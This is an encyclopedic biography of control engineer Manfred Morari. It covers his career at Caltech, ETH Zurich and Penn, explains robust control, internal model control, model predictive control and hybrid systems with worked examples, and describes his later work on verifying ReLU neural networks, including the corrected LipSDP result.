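# Manfred Morari: a career in control engineering, from chemical plants to neural network verification

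## Training, posts and honours

Manfred Morari, born in Graz, Austria, in 1951, is a control engineer. He is known for his work on robust control (control that still works when the designer's equations are somewhat wrong), model predictive control (which uses a model to keep re-planning future commands) and hybrid systems (which combine continuous motion with switches or logical rules). He trained as a chemical engineer, held chairs at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and ETH Zurich, and moved to the University of Pennsylvania when he reached the Swiss retirement age. There he and his co-authors took up the newer problem of proving that a trained neural network will keep its outputs within stated limits.

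Verifying neural networks is closer to control engineering than it sounds. Control engineers make machines correct themselves, and much of their work is proving, before anyone switches the machine on, that the corrections won't make matters worse. A neural network that steers a car or sets a valve needs the same sort of proof, but the proof is harder to get because the network's rule came from training and no engineer wrote it down. Looking back over forty years of work in *Computation and uncertainty*, Morari (2016) named the two subjects in the title as the themes that had dominated it. Both arise with a neural network, because its designer doesn't know in advance everything it will do, and finding out takes a great deal of computing.

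### Some basic terms

A heated room is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The room is the plant, which is what control engineers call any physical system that they want to control, be it a distillation column, a car or a building. The thermostat is the controller: it reads the thermometer and sets the heater. Feedback means that the measured temperature determines the next command, so that the effect of one command shapes the one after it. Room and thermostat, acting on each other in this way, form a closed loop. (A heater on a timer has no feedback, and will run to schedule with the window open.)

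Stability means, roughly, that the loop settles down after something disturbs it. Feedback doesn't guarantee this, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the thermostat acts once an hour. Left alone, the room closes a tenth of the gap between its present temperature and the temperature at which it would settle. An extra kilowatt for an hour warms it by *b* degrees, and the thermostat adds *K* kilowatts for every degree that the room is too cold, or takes off as much for every degree that it is too warm. Then

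gap in an hour's time = (0.9 − *bK*) × gap now.

The loop is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. With *b* = 1 and *K* = 1, the factor is −0.1, so a room that is five degrees too cold is half a degree too warm an hour later and practically on target after that. With *K* = 2, the factor is −1.1, so the same room becomes five and a half degrees too warm, and every swing is bigger than the last.

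In practice the swings would stop growing, because the heater can't deliver less than zero power or more than its maximum. Limits like these are called constraints. Some come from the equipment and some from people, who may insist that the room never fall below 18 degrees. The formula above doesn't include constraints, so it holds only while the heater stays within its range.

Model uncertainty is the difference between the plant and the equations the designer used. If the designer believes that *b* is 1, then *K* = 1 is close to ideal. But if the actual room is smaller and *b* is 2, the factor is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, and the thermostat is unstable. A robust design starts from the range of values *b* could take. If the designer knows only that *b* lies between 1 and 2, then *K* = 0.5 gives factors between 0.4 and −0.1. This design is slower than the ideal one in the room the designer expected,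 but it is stable in every room in the range.

Morari's own group worked on the full-size version of this example. In 2011 LIDS Magazine, published by a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a heating system from ETH that uses weather forecasts and electricity prices to calculate when in the day a building should draw more power.

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The whole network therefore divides its inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula plus a constant in each. Morari's group knew functions of this kind well from its research on hybrid systems.

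### From Graz to Caltech

According to Control Global's *Across an ocean and to the frontier of control theory* (2026), Morari was led to engineering by a schoolteacher in Graz who taught chemistry, physics and mathematics with unusual enthusiasm. He took his diploma in chemical engineering at ETH in 1974. A mentor there had studied at the University of Minnesota, which had one of the strongest chemical engineering departments in the world, and encouraged him to apply. "I never worked harder in my life," Morari said of the years that followed.

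Morari had two advisors at Minnesota. George Stephanopoulos, an assistant professor only a few years older, treated him more as a collaborator than as a student. Rutherford Aris had published with Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the best sequence of decisions.

In a 2011 speech published by the American Automatic Control Council (AACC), Morari recalled that interest in process control, the control of chemical plants and the like, was close to an all-time low around 1975. Enthusiasts had oversold the mathematical theory of optimal control for more than a decade, disappointment had followed, and many people advised him against writing a thesis in the field. The field's main American conference drew barely 300 people in 1979. Stephanopoulos persuaded him that researchers should have been designing plants that are easy to control,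 instead of designing controllers for badly designed plants.

Morari finished his PhD in 1977. Academic Tree's *Manfred Morari* gives the thesis title as "Studies in the synthesis of control structures for chemical processes". In a 1984 letter, his student Sigurd Skogestad reported that Morari himself thought the thesis somewhat outdated and mainly of academic interest. Skogestad (2011) reproduces the letter in *MIMO Controllability and Decentralized and Plantwide Control*. Skogestad came to rate the early work higher, and he traces the idea of self-optimizing control to it. Self-optimizing control means choosing what to hold constant so that a plant stays near its best operating point without constant recalculation. He adds that the field largely forgot the idea until the late 1990s. Morari says that what he mainly learned at Minnesota was how to formulate a problem worth solving.

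From 1977 to 1983 Morari taught chemical engineering at the University of Wisconsin, where his senior colleague Harmon Ray gave him frank advice. James Rawlings, then Ray's doctoral student, sat in on Morari's graduate class and later became a leading theorist of model predictive control. Carlos Garcia, who completed his PhD under Morari in 1982, became a pioneer of the method at Shell. Also in 1982, at a workshop in Interlaken, Morari met John Doyle, Gunter Stein and, as he remembers it, nearly everyone else who would soon advance robust control.

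Morari joined the Caltech faculty in 1983, and Doyle followed soon afterwards. They worked together for almost a decade and, with other colleagues, founded an interdisciplinary programme called Control and Dynamical Systems. Schmidt Sciences' *Richard M. Murray*, a biography of another founder, dates the programme to 1993. Morari became its executive officer (Caltech's term for the head of such a unit) and held the McCollum-Corcoran chair of chemical engineering.

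The theses Morari supervised at Caltech show how close his group stayed to industry. Those listed in Caltech Library's *Morari, Manfred* include work on robust control of distillation columns, control of paper manufacturing with uncertain model parameters, and cost targets for heat exchanger networks. The list continues to 1998, well after he had left.

### ETH Zurich and Penn

Morari left Caltech for ETH in 1994, not in 1991 as some short biographies have it. In an email of 7 March 1994, included in Skogestad (2011), *Early Caltech years*, he announced that he had accepted ETH's offer to succeed M. Mansour and would leave on 15 May, at first on a year's leave of absence in case he couldn't readjust to Europe. In a 2011 speech, he said he had returned to Switzerland 17 years earlier. L4DC's *Manfred Morari*, a biography for a conference at MIT, also lists him as head of ETH's Automatic Control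 Laboratory from 1994 to 2008, and as head of the whole Department of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering from 2009 to 2012.

The new post placed Morari, a chemical engineer, in an electrical engineering department. He was used to plants that take minutes or hours to respond, while his new colleagues worked with circuits that respond in microseconds or less. That difference led to much of the group's later research on fast computation. Morari told LIDS Magazine that his approach at ETH balanced theory, computation and application. For applications, the group depended on companies such as Ford and Siemens, which let it try its algorithms on products in development.

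Morari had long-standing ties with industry. AACC's *Manfred Morari* lists appointments with Exxon and the British chemical company ICI, seats on the technical advisory boards of several large corporations, and visiting positions at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Control Global adds Shell, BP and United Technologies to the companies that employed or consulted him. Morari says he contributed theory and in return got to see the messy problems of operating plants.

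Swiss universities retire their professors at 65, and Morari reached that age in 2016. He wanted to keep working, several North American institutions invited him, and he chose Penn. By October of that year he was lecturing there as a Distinguished Faculty Fellow. *Thirty Faculty Join University of Pennsylvania’s School of Engineering and Applied Science* (Lerner, 2017) listed his fields as model predictive control and biomedical and chemical process systems, but not neural networks. Some biographies call him a practice professor, but the university's own directory entry, Penn Engineering's *Manfred Morari*, lists him as an adjunct professor of electrical and systems engineering.

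Descriptions of Morari's move to Penn differ. He told Control Global that the talent there made it a perfect place to "move into a different area". The chapter list of inControl's *ep30* (2025), a podcast interview with him, instead puts his second ETH period under "Change" and his Penn years under "Continuity". Both can be right if he kept asking the same kind of question about a different object of study.

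### Honours

The US National Academy of Engineering elected Morari in 1993, while he was still at Caltech, so it must have been recognising his process control work, not his later work in Zurich. In 2005 the IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers, gave him its Control Systems Award. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Manfred Morari* page, he won it for early work, both theoretical and applied, on hybrid systems, model predictive control and the robust control of industrial processes.

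Five years later the IEEE Control Systems Society gave him its Bode Lecture Prize, for "distinguished contributions to the theory and industrial impact of model predictive control". In his prize lecture, *The Role of Theory in Control Practice* (Morari, 2010), he reused the title of a talk from twenty years earlier to review what had succeeded since then and what had failed.

Morari received the Bellman Control Heritage Award in 2011. The AACC describes it as the highest recognition of professional achievement for control engineers and scientists in the United States. Aris had won it in 1992 and Ray in 2000. Morari's citation is almost word for word the same as the one he received in 2005. In his speech, he said he would never claim that his group had made the most significant contributions in these areas, "but we were there at the beginning".

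Morari's most recent honour is from industry. He entered the Process Automation Hall of Fame, run by the trade magazine *Control*, in 2026 with S. Joe Qin and Peter Morgan. Existing members nominate and elect new ones, as Control Global's *Vasser, Schleiss, Hedengren elected to Control’s Process Automation Hall of Fame* (2025) explains. Control Global's *Process Automation Hall of Fame 2026* (2026) credits his work on model predictive control with shaping how modern plants run, especially those with many interacting variables. He was honoured for work that predates his move to Penn ten years earlier.

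He has also received the AACC's Eckman and Ragazzini awards, three awards from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the McGraw Research Award for engineering educators, the Nordic Process Control Award and an honorary doctorate from Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania. He was elected to the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering in 2015.

### Students

The Bellman Award surprised Morari, because he had written in support of another candidate. Several of his former graduate students had nominated him. He told the audience that they had done the work that qualified him for the award and were now responsible for his getting it too. He was partly being polite, but the work credited to him was nearly always done by a group.

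By then he counted 64 PhD students and about 25 postdocs. "I regard this group of former co-workers as my most important legacy," he said. Of them, 27 held professorships, in places from South Korea to Buenos Aires, and about 15 more had gone into finance, management consulting or law. One alumnus told him that no other university institute in Switzerland had supplied as many young consultants to McKinsey's Swiss office.

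An academic family tree that his former student Holcomb (2011) compiled that November supports these numbers. It lists 65 of Morari's PhD students by name, from 1981 to 2011, followed by their own students. Four of the Caltech graduates, Skogestad, Francis J. Doyle III, Jay Lee and Richard Braatz, had already supervised 102 doctorates between them. More than half of the 65 finished in 2000 or later, when Morari was at ETH.

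Morari told Control Global that resources at ETH Zurich were "almost unlimited". But he noticed that incoming graduate students were prepared differently from those he knew in elite American programmes, so he began to recruit more widely, in southern and eastern Europe. Many of the people he found there became prominent in control engineering. Some of his ETH students left the field, including Pascal Grieder, who completed his PhD in 2004 and went on to run the Swiss postal service.

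## Control from explicit models: theorems, algorithms and industrial use

When Morari accepted the Bellman Award in 2011, he said that his group had several times been lucky enough to start on a subject before most of the field noticed it. His three examples in the speech, which the AACC published, were designing plants that are easy to control, designing controllers that tolerate a wrong model, and making model predictive control (MPC) fast enough for electronics. All of this work starts from equations that an engineer has written for the plant. It also combines proofs, algorithms and trials on equipment, which fits his view in *Hybrid systems* (2005) that theory, computation and applications together "define the evolution of the field of control".

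The research on easily controlled plants was a reaction to disappointment with optimal control, which Morari said had been "hyped so much for more than a decade that disillusionment was unavoidable". Within a few years the subject, which he had taken up with Stephanopoulos, had its own workshops and conferences. A distillation column that Morari studied in the 1980s shows how much the design of the plant matters, but understanding why requires some knowledge of robust control.

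### Internal model control

Hardly anyone used the term "robust control" in the early 1980s. Morari's group came to the subject from applications, where the model was always somewhat wrong. Its first well-known method for handling this error was internal model control, which Carlos Garcia and Morari published in 1982. A textbook chapter on InformIT still treats it as the basis for designing controllers.

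The controller contains a model of the plant and sends the model every command that it sends the plant. It corrects only for differences between the plant's output and the model's, which arise when something disturbs the plant or the model is wrong.

Take a tank of water with an electric heater. Let *y* be the water's temperature above its surroundings and *u* the heater's power, and suppose that

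τ × (rate of change of *y*) + *y* = *ku*.

At constant power the temperature settles at *ku*, completing about 63% of the change in time τ. Engineers write *s* for "rate of change of", so the equation becomes (τ*s* + 1)*y* = *ku*, and the fraction *k*/(τ*s* + 1) represents the plant.

To make *y* follow a target *r* exactly, the controller would have to invert this fraction, and whenever the target jumped it would demand infinite power. Internal model control therefore multiplies the inverse by a filter, 1/(λ*s* + 1), so that the temperature approaches its target with time constant λ. The result is

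*Q* = (τ*s* + 1) / (*k*(λ*s* + 1)).

The controller applies *Q* to the target minus the mismatch between plant and model. The model's output is *ku*/(τ*s* + 1), so

*u* = *Q* × (*r* − *y* + *ku*/(τ*s* + 1)).

Collecting the terms in *u*, and noticing that *Q* times the model is just 1/(λ*s* + 1), gives

*u* = (τ/(*k*λ)) × (1 + 1/(τ*s*)) × (*r* − *y*).

Since 1/*s* means "accumulated over time", this is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a type widely used in industry. One part of its command is proportional to the present error and the other to the accumulated error. Its gain is τ/(*k*λ) and its integral time is τ. The plant fixes *k* and τ, so the engineer chooses only λ.

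A small λ makes the loop fast and fragile. Suppose that the thermometer responds one minute late and that the model leaves this out. The loop is then stable only if λ is more than 2/π, or about 0.64 minutes. With λ = 2 the tank behaves, and with λ = 0.5 its temperature swings more and more widely. (An error in *k* alone does less damage in this example. It changes how fast the tank responds, but not whether it settles.)

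For many models common in the process industries, the same procedure gives PI controllers, or PID controllers, which also respond to the error's rate of change. Rivera, Morari and Skogestad (1986), in *Internal model control*, derived formulas that let a plant operator retune a loop by changing a single number. Skogestad (2003), in *Simple analytic rules for model reduction and PID controller tuning*, wrote that these rules had won "widespread industrial acceptance", but he changed the integral term. He did so because, with an integral time of τ, the tank takes a time of order τ to recover fully from a disturbance in its heating, however small λ is, and in some plants τ is practically infinite.

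### A column that magnifies small errors

A heater that delivers 20% too much power does little harm in a control system with one command and one measurement, but an error of that size can ruin a design with two of each.

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. The lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom, and the operator can adjust the reflux (liquid sent back down from the top) and the boilup (vapour sent up from the bottom). Product purity depends strongly on the difference between the two flows, because that difference determines how much material leaves at each end. Raising both flows together has little effect. In *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (1988), Skogestad, Morari and Doyle modelled a column whose two products were each 99% pure. Its gain was 1.972 in the most sensitive direction and 0.0139 in the least sensitive one.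 The ratio, 141.7, is the condition number, and engineers call a plant with a high condition number ill-conditioned.

In this model, raising the top composition by one unit without changing the bottom one requires increasing the reflux by 39.9 and the boilup by 39.4. The result depends almost entirely on the difference between these changes, which is only 0.5. If the reflux changes by 20% more than intended and the boilup by 20% less, the changes become 47.9 and 31.5, and the difference grows to 16.4. Without correction, the top composition would move by about 15 units instead of one.

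Feedback does correct it eventually, but in the simulation both compositions rose to about 6 before settling at 1 and 0. The controller was designed with the internal model control procedure, which Skogestad and his co-authors listed among the methods that generally fail on ill-conditioned plants. Morari thus helped to show where the method fails, six years after publishing it. Zafiriou and Morari (1990), in *Internal Model Control*, describe a two-step procedure whose first step assumes that the model has no error. For this column, that means inverting the plant as though inputs of 39.9 and 39.4 could be delivered exactly.

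A simpler controller, which ran the two loops separately, was much less sensitive to the errors, but it needed a time constant of 30 minutes in the difficult direction. Adjusting the flow of top product directly, instead of the reflux, worked better. That flow fixes how much leaves at each end, so an error in the boilup can't change those amounts. With the same 20% errors, the response was almost as good as with none, even though the condition number was still 70.8. The column had been hard to control largely because of which flows someone had chosen to adjust, much as Morari and Stephanopoulos had argued.

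A simulation tests one error at a time and can easily miss the worst one, so Skogestad and colleagues also used the structured singular value, written μ. The engineer specifies how large each error may be and how good the response has to be. If μ stays below 1 at every frequency, the loop meets that standard for every error in the specified range. This guarantee doesn't cover errors the engineer left out.

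The three also admitted that their model was very crude, and they ran no tests on an actual column. The paper still won a major prize from the IEEE Control Systems Society. *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* (Skogestad and Morari, 1988), a more realistic study from the same year, was more encouraging. It found that controllers based on a simplified linear model could perform acceptably despite the mismatch, but a decoupler, which tries to cancel the effect of each command on the other product, was still unacceptable.

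### Model predictive control

Industry was using MPC, which Morari did not invent, before academics had much theory for it. Richalet, Rault and colleagues (1978) described an early version that had already run in complex industrial applications for more than a year. At Shell, Charlie Cutler developed Dynamic Matrix Control, which became one of the best-known forms of the method. The conference paper on it dates from 1980, and a version that handles constraints by quadratic programming dates from 1986 (bibliography of O'Reilly's *Techniques of Model-Based Control*). James Rawlings, who took up the subject after a conference in 1988, recalled in his Bellman speech that there "wasn't really any supporting theory to speak of" at the time.

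The attraction was that MPC deals with limits directly. A PI controller can ask for more power than the heater has, and somebody then has to patch up the consequences. MPC plans within the limits from the start. At each step it solves the following problem, in which the state *x* is a list of numbers describing the plant's present condition:

choose *u*₀, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ to minimize the total cost of the predicted states and commands,

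subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ, with *x*₀ equal to the measured state, and to the limits on every state and command.

The cost function usually adds up weighted squares, so large deviations count much more than small ones. The controller applies only *u*₀, then measures the state and solves the whole problem again. Without this repetition, it would follow a fixed sequence of inputs, and the effects of any error in the model would accumulate.

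With a linear model and squared costs, each problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve reliably. A refinery's computer has minutes to solve it, but the circuits Morari encountered at ETH allowed far less time. Many engineers assumed that MPC was only for slow plants, and he set out to "dispel the myth". In his speech he shared the credit for the resulting "fast MPC" with a couple of other groups, including Graham Goodwin's.

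### Turning switches into arithmetic

Besides the problem of speed, many of the new plants also switched between discrete modes. A gearbox, for example, is in one gear or another, and no smooth equation describes the change. Engineers commonly handled such switching with rules of thumb. Bemporad and Morari (1999), in *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints*, included it in the optimization instead.

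Bemporad and Morari gave each logical condition a variable that can be only 0 or 1, and replaced the logic with inequalities. If δ₁ and δ₂ stand for two conditions, "at least one of them holds" becomes δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1, and "if the first holds, so does the second" becomes δ₁ ≤ δ₂. Translations like these go back to the 1970s. Bemporad and Morari combined them with the plant's equations of motion in a single framework for control.

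A small example comes from Morari, in *Hybrid System Analysis and Control via Mixed Integer Optimization*. The state lies between −10 and 10, and its next value is 0.8*x* + *u* if *x* is zero or more, and −0.8*x* + *u* if *x* is negative. Let δ be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. One formula then covers both:

next *x* = 1.6δ*x* − 0.8*x* + *u*.

The product δ*x* is still a problem, because a linear program can't multiply two unknowns. So Morari replaces it with a new variable *z* and adds

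−10δ ≤ *z* ≤ 10δ

*x* − 10(1 − δ) ≤ *z* ≤ *x* + 10(1 − δ).

The first line forces *z* to be 0 when δ is 0, and the second forces *z* to equal *x* when δ is 1, so *z* always equals δ*x*. Two more inequalities tie δ to the sign of *x*. Everything is now linear except for the requirement that δ be a whole number.

Meeting that requirement takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of 0/1 variables, and every extra step of planning adds more of them. A single switch over 20 steps allows about a million on-off sequences. Good solvers discard most of these in bulk, but they are not guaranteed to, and Morari conceded that solving time might in principle limit the method to very slow plants.

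Bemporad and Morari proved that their controller is stable if every plan ends at the desired resting point. The plans don't have to be optimal, as long as the one chosen at each step keeps lowering the value of the objective function. So the controller can stop the solver when time runs out and use a plan that meets this condition. This reduces performance, but the controller remains stable.

### Solving the problem in advance

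Another way to save time is to do all the optimizing before the plant starts. Take a plant with *x*⁺ = *x* + *u*, where *x*⁺ is the next state and *u* must lie between −1 and 1. Let the controller plan a single step, at a cost of

*u*² + (*x* + *u*)².

The slope of this cost with respect to *u* is 2*u* + 2(*x* + *u*), which is zero at *u* = −*x*/2. That command is within the limits as long as *x* is between −2 and 2. For a larger *x*, the cost keeps falling until *u* reaches its limit, so the limit is the best choice. The complete solution is

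| State | Best command |
|---|---|
| *x* below −2 | *u* = 1 |
| *x* from −2 to 2 | *u* = −*x*/2 |
| *x* above 2 | *u* = −1 |

The controller finds the row for the present state and applies the formula, so it no longer has to optimize anything. Starting from 3, the plant goes to 2, then 1, then 0.5.

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) showed that linear plants with limits and squared costs have solutions of this kind in general, and gave an algorithm for finding them. The rule is piecewise affine, with one formula for each combination of limits that the best plan reaches, and it has no jumps at the boundaries. Engineers call this explicit MPC. Two groups share the credit, as Alberto Bemporad and Morari wrote the paper with Vivek Dua and Efstratios Pistikopoulos of Imperial College London, where parametric programming (solving an optimization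 problem for all values of its data at once) was an established speciality.

Besides speed, Bemporad cites the code's simplicity and a known limit on the number of iterations it needs in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*. Both matter a lot in a car, where the controller must issue its next command within a few hundredths of a second. Morari's group distributed software for these calculations, the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, to which other groups also contributed. It was downloaded more than 8,000 times in three years, according to AACC's *Manfred Morari*.

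The main objection is the size of the table. Planning one step gave three rows, because the command could be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Planning ten steps allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Many never occur, but *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) points out that in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints.

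One alternative is to return to real-time optimization with a better solver, which often works better than a precomputed table on larger systems. Morari wrote in *Fast Model Predictive Control* that by 2015 faster computers and new algorithms had made MPC suitable for "essentially any size and time scale". That claim is reasonable for many quadratic programs, but a plant with many switches can still be too hard to optimize in real time.

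The other reply is to approximate. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* replaces the one huge table with tables for several smaller problems and a fixed number of look-ups. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) uses a more compact formula to keep a satellite pointed in the right direction, and other researchers have fitted neural networks to the table. All of these save memory, but the stability proof was for the exact rule, so the approximate one needs a separate check.

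### Cars, power converters and buildings

Traction control combined these ideas in a car. A tyre pushes the car harder when it slips a little than when it doesn't slip, but it loses grip if it slips too much. A traction controller therefore aims for a target slip, which Hrovat and Fodor (2019), both of Ford, describe as lower in corners and higher when the driver accelerates hard in a nearly straight line. Two or more straight lines describe the relation between slip and force reasonably well, so the car can be modelled as a hybrid system. In *An MPC/hybrid system approach to traction control*, Borrelli, Bemporad and colleagues (2006) wrote the model with 0/1 variables, solved the control problem in advance and tried the resulting rule on a prototype. Two of the four authors worked for Ford. Morari wasn't an author, but Francesco Borrelli had done his doctorate under him and Bemporad. Almost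 all of the book that came out of that doctorate, *Constrained Optimal Control of Linear and Hybrid Systems* (2003), draws on Borrelli's work with the two of them.

Hrovat, Di Cairano and colleagues report in *The Development of Model Predictive Control in Automotive Industry* that this project's hybrid controller reduced the peak deviation from the desired slip by up to 20% on ice. The controller ran on a Pentium II laptop and issued a command every 20 milliseconds. They believed it was the first hybrid MPC to run in a vehicle. The 20% figure is relative to MPC based on a single linear model, not to the traction control in ordinary cars.

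The influence on the car industry went beyond this project. Ford had been exploring MPC since the early 1990s, prompted by what Hrovat and colleagues call a "landmark survey" by Morari and his co-workers. In simulation, half a second's warning of an extra load cut the dip in an idling engine's speed by a factor of up to ten. Ford later ran explicit MPC in a prototype with a 4.6-litre V8 engine, where it recovered better than the existing controller when the power steering pump suddenly came on. Some of the ETH group's ideas also reached customers. LIDS Magazine reported in 2011 that Daimler and Ford were using a stability or traction system with features from Morari's group, though it didn't specify which.

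Power converters suit hybrid control because they change one voltage into another by rapidly opening and closing electronic switches. They were also Morari's favourite evidence that MPC could be fast. He told the magazine that, after a decade of work, his group could apply the methods to processes that react "in microseconds" instead of tens of minutes. He did not say in that interview or in his Bellman speech how much energy or wear the faster controllers saved.

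Buildings, by contrast, warm up and cool down over hours, so the computer has plenty of time. MPC helps by planning ahead. If the forecast is for a sunny afternoon, for instance, it can heat less in the morning. Morari co-wrote papers on the use of weather forecasts and on a trial in a Swiss office building. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) cites both and includes its own field demonstration.

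In the Swiss trial, MPC ran a fully occupied office building for seven months and kept it comfortable. In simulations, MPC did better than the building's previous controller on both energy use and comfort. But Morari and his co-authors concluded that in similar buildings, savings in running costs alone probably wouldn't pay for setting up the system.

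## The move to Penn and proofs about trained neural networks

Morari used his move from ETH to Penn to switch his research to the combination of learning and control, according to Control Global.

In October 2016 Morari lectured in Magdeburg, Germany, and the abstract in Max Planck Institute Magdeburg's *Magdeburg Lectures on Optimization and Control* (2016) doesn't yet mention neural networks. He planned to describe how fast-growing computing power had affected his group's methods for handling uncertainty, with examples from process control, cars and power systems. That description also fits his next project, in which the uncertain component was a neural network.

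Robust control engineers have a standard method for handling a component that is too hard to describe exactly. They write down inequalities that the component always satisfies, then prove the desired property from those inequalities alone. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) applied this method to trained neural networks in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. A single ReLU unit is easy to describe exactly, but 100 of them can be on or off in up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time.

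### Proving that outputs stay within limits

A ReLU unit receives a number *x* and outputs *y* = max(0, *x*). Three conditions describe it exactly:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, and *y*(*y* − *x*) = 0.

The equation leaves two possibilities, *y* = 0 and *y* = *x*, and the inequalities pick the larger one.

Suppose that *x* lies between −1 and 1, and that an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. (This is obvious, but the proof has the same form as for a big network.) The range of *x* can be written as 1 − *x*² ≥ 0. Now take the identity

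1 − *y* = ½(1 − *x*²) − *y*(*y* − *x*) + ½(*x* − *y*)² + ½(1 − *y*)²,

which holds for any two numbers, as multiplying it out confirms. On the right, ½(1 − *x*²) can't be negative for an allowed input, *y*(*y* − *x*) is zero for a ReLU, and squares are never negative. So 1 − *y* can't be negative either, which proves the limit.

The numbers ½ and −1 in front of the conditions are called multipliers. A multiplier on an inequality must not be negative, because that would reverse the inequality, while a multiplier on an equation can have either sign. In a real network the conditions also contain the trained weights, since each unit's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and a computer has to find multipliers that make the remaining terms a sum of squares. The terms are a sum of squares exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the search is a semidefinite program,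 which standard software can solve.

If the solver finds suitable multipliers, every input in the set gives a safe output, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. If it finds none, the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe in a way that this kind of proof cannot show.

Fazlyab and colleagues made failure less common in two ways. Before solving, they computed rough limits on each unit's input. A unit whose input can't be negative passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero, so they could impose stricter conditions on both. They also added conditions linking pairs of units, based on the fact that the outputs of two ReLUs never differ by more than their inputs do, or in the opposite direction. In their tests these links didn't help within a single layer but tightened the bounds considerably in deep networks. However, the number of pairs grows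 with the square of the number of units. Most pairs were redundant, and they had no way to tell in advance which ones mattered.

For one comparison they generated random networks with ten inputs, let each input vary by 0.2 either side of 1, and asked how large the single output could get. These are averages over 100 networks of each depth:

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | Their bound | Earlier semidefinite bound | Linear programming bound |
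|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | not given | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 5 | not given | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

The exact method assigns 0/1 variables to units, much as Bemporad and Morari had done for the switches in a hybrid system, and it too slows down sharply as the problem grows. Its average time rose from 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer to 26 seconds with two. The new method took 8 seconds with two layers and 165 with five, compared with 208 seconds for the earlier semidefinite method with five. Linear programming took almost no time.

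The new bound is the tightest of the three, but it loosens with depth, from about 5% above the exact maximum for one layer to 24% for two. There is no exact value for five layers, so the bound of 218.8 could be close to the true maximum or far above it.

### How much a network can magnify a change

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify any change in its input. It applies to all inputs, whereas the safety test covers one chosen set. If an image classifier with Lipschitz constant *L* scores the right answer at least *m* higher than every other answer, no change to the image smaller than *m*/(√2 *L*) can alter its answer. In a control loop, the same constant limits how strongly the network reacts to a small change in a measurement, which helps prove stability.

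Computing the constant exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers look for upper limits. The quick way is to work out the most that each layer's weights can magnify a change, and multiply the results. The one-state MPC rule shows how this can go wrong, because it is also a small ReLU network:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ½ReLU(*x* + 2) + ½ReLU(*x* − 2).

The rule is steepest between −2 and 2, where its slope is −½, so its Lipschitz constant is ½. The first layer sends the input to two units, which magnifies a change by √2. The second multiplies their outputs by −½ and ½, which magnifies a change by at most 1/√2. The product of these two factors is 1, twice the true value. The second layer would magnify a change by the full 1/√2 only if the two units changed by equal amounts in opposite directions, which they can't do because both respond to the same input.

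Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, with Morari among the authors, used multipliers again. Let the input change by *d* and the outputs of the two units by *p* and *q*. A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so *p*(*d* − *p*) ≥ 0 and *q*(*d* − *q*) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by ½(*q* − *p*), and

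¼*d*² − ¼(*q* − *p*)² = ½*p*(*d* − *p*) + ½*q*(*d* − *q*) + ¼(*d* − *p* − *q*)².

Nothing on the right can be negative. The output therefore changes by at most half as much as the input, which is the exact answer. In the paper's notation, the multiplier matrix is ¼*I*, the program's minimum is ρ = ¼, and the bound is √ρ = ½. (The paper's conditions carry an extra factor of 2, which is why the multipliers appear as ½ in the identity.)

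On networks with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, the version with one multiplier per unit gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. Its running time grew much faster than the network's size, from 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units to 735 seconds for one of 3,000. The largest test network, with 50,000 units in 500 layers, took only about 12 minutes, but the researchers had split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds for the pieces, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying layer by layer.

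The original paper also included LipSDP-Network, a version that linked every pair of units and that the researchers described as the most accurate. But it was wrong, and Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) gave a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their network has two hidden units and closely follows part of a cosine curve, whose steepest slope is 1, yet LipSDP-Network would certify a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to zero for it.

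Two ReLU units illustrate the mistake. If the input of one rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of the other rises from 0 to 1, the first input rises more, but its output stays at zero while the other output rises by 1. The faulty condition ruled this out. Linking two units is correct at a single network input, as in the safety test, but a Lipschitz constant involves comparing two network inputs. The original text had even cited as a strength of the method that its bounds almost coincided with a simple lower limit on the true constant.

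In their revised paper, Fazlyab and colleagues drop LipSDP-Network and give each unit its own multiplier, with no links between units. They keep links only in an appendix, for the case where one of the two inputs is fixed. The comparison on handwritten digits remains valid because it used the sound versions, and the value of ½ for the small network also remains valid. Pauli and colleagues also used the sound versions, to train networks that never exceed a chosen Lipschitz bound.

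### Following the network around the loop

A neural network trained only to imitate the commands of model predictive control (MPC) may not respect the plant's limits. Even a controller that keeps every command within limits can later steer the plant into a dangerous state, so engineers also need proofs about the closed loop. In their safety paper, Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units to imitate MPC on an unstable plant with two states.

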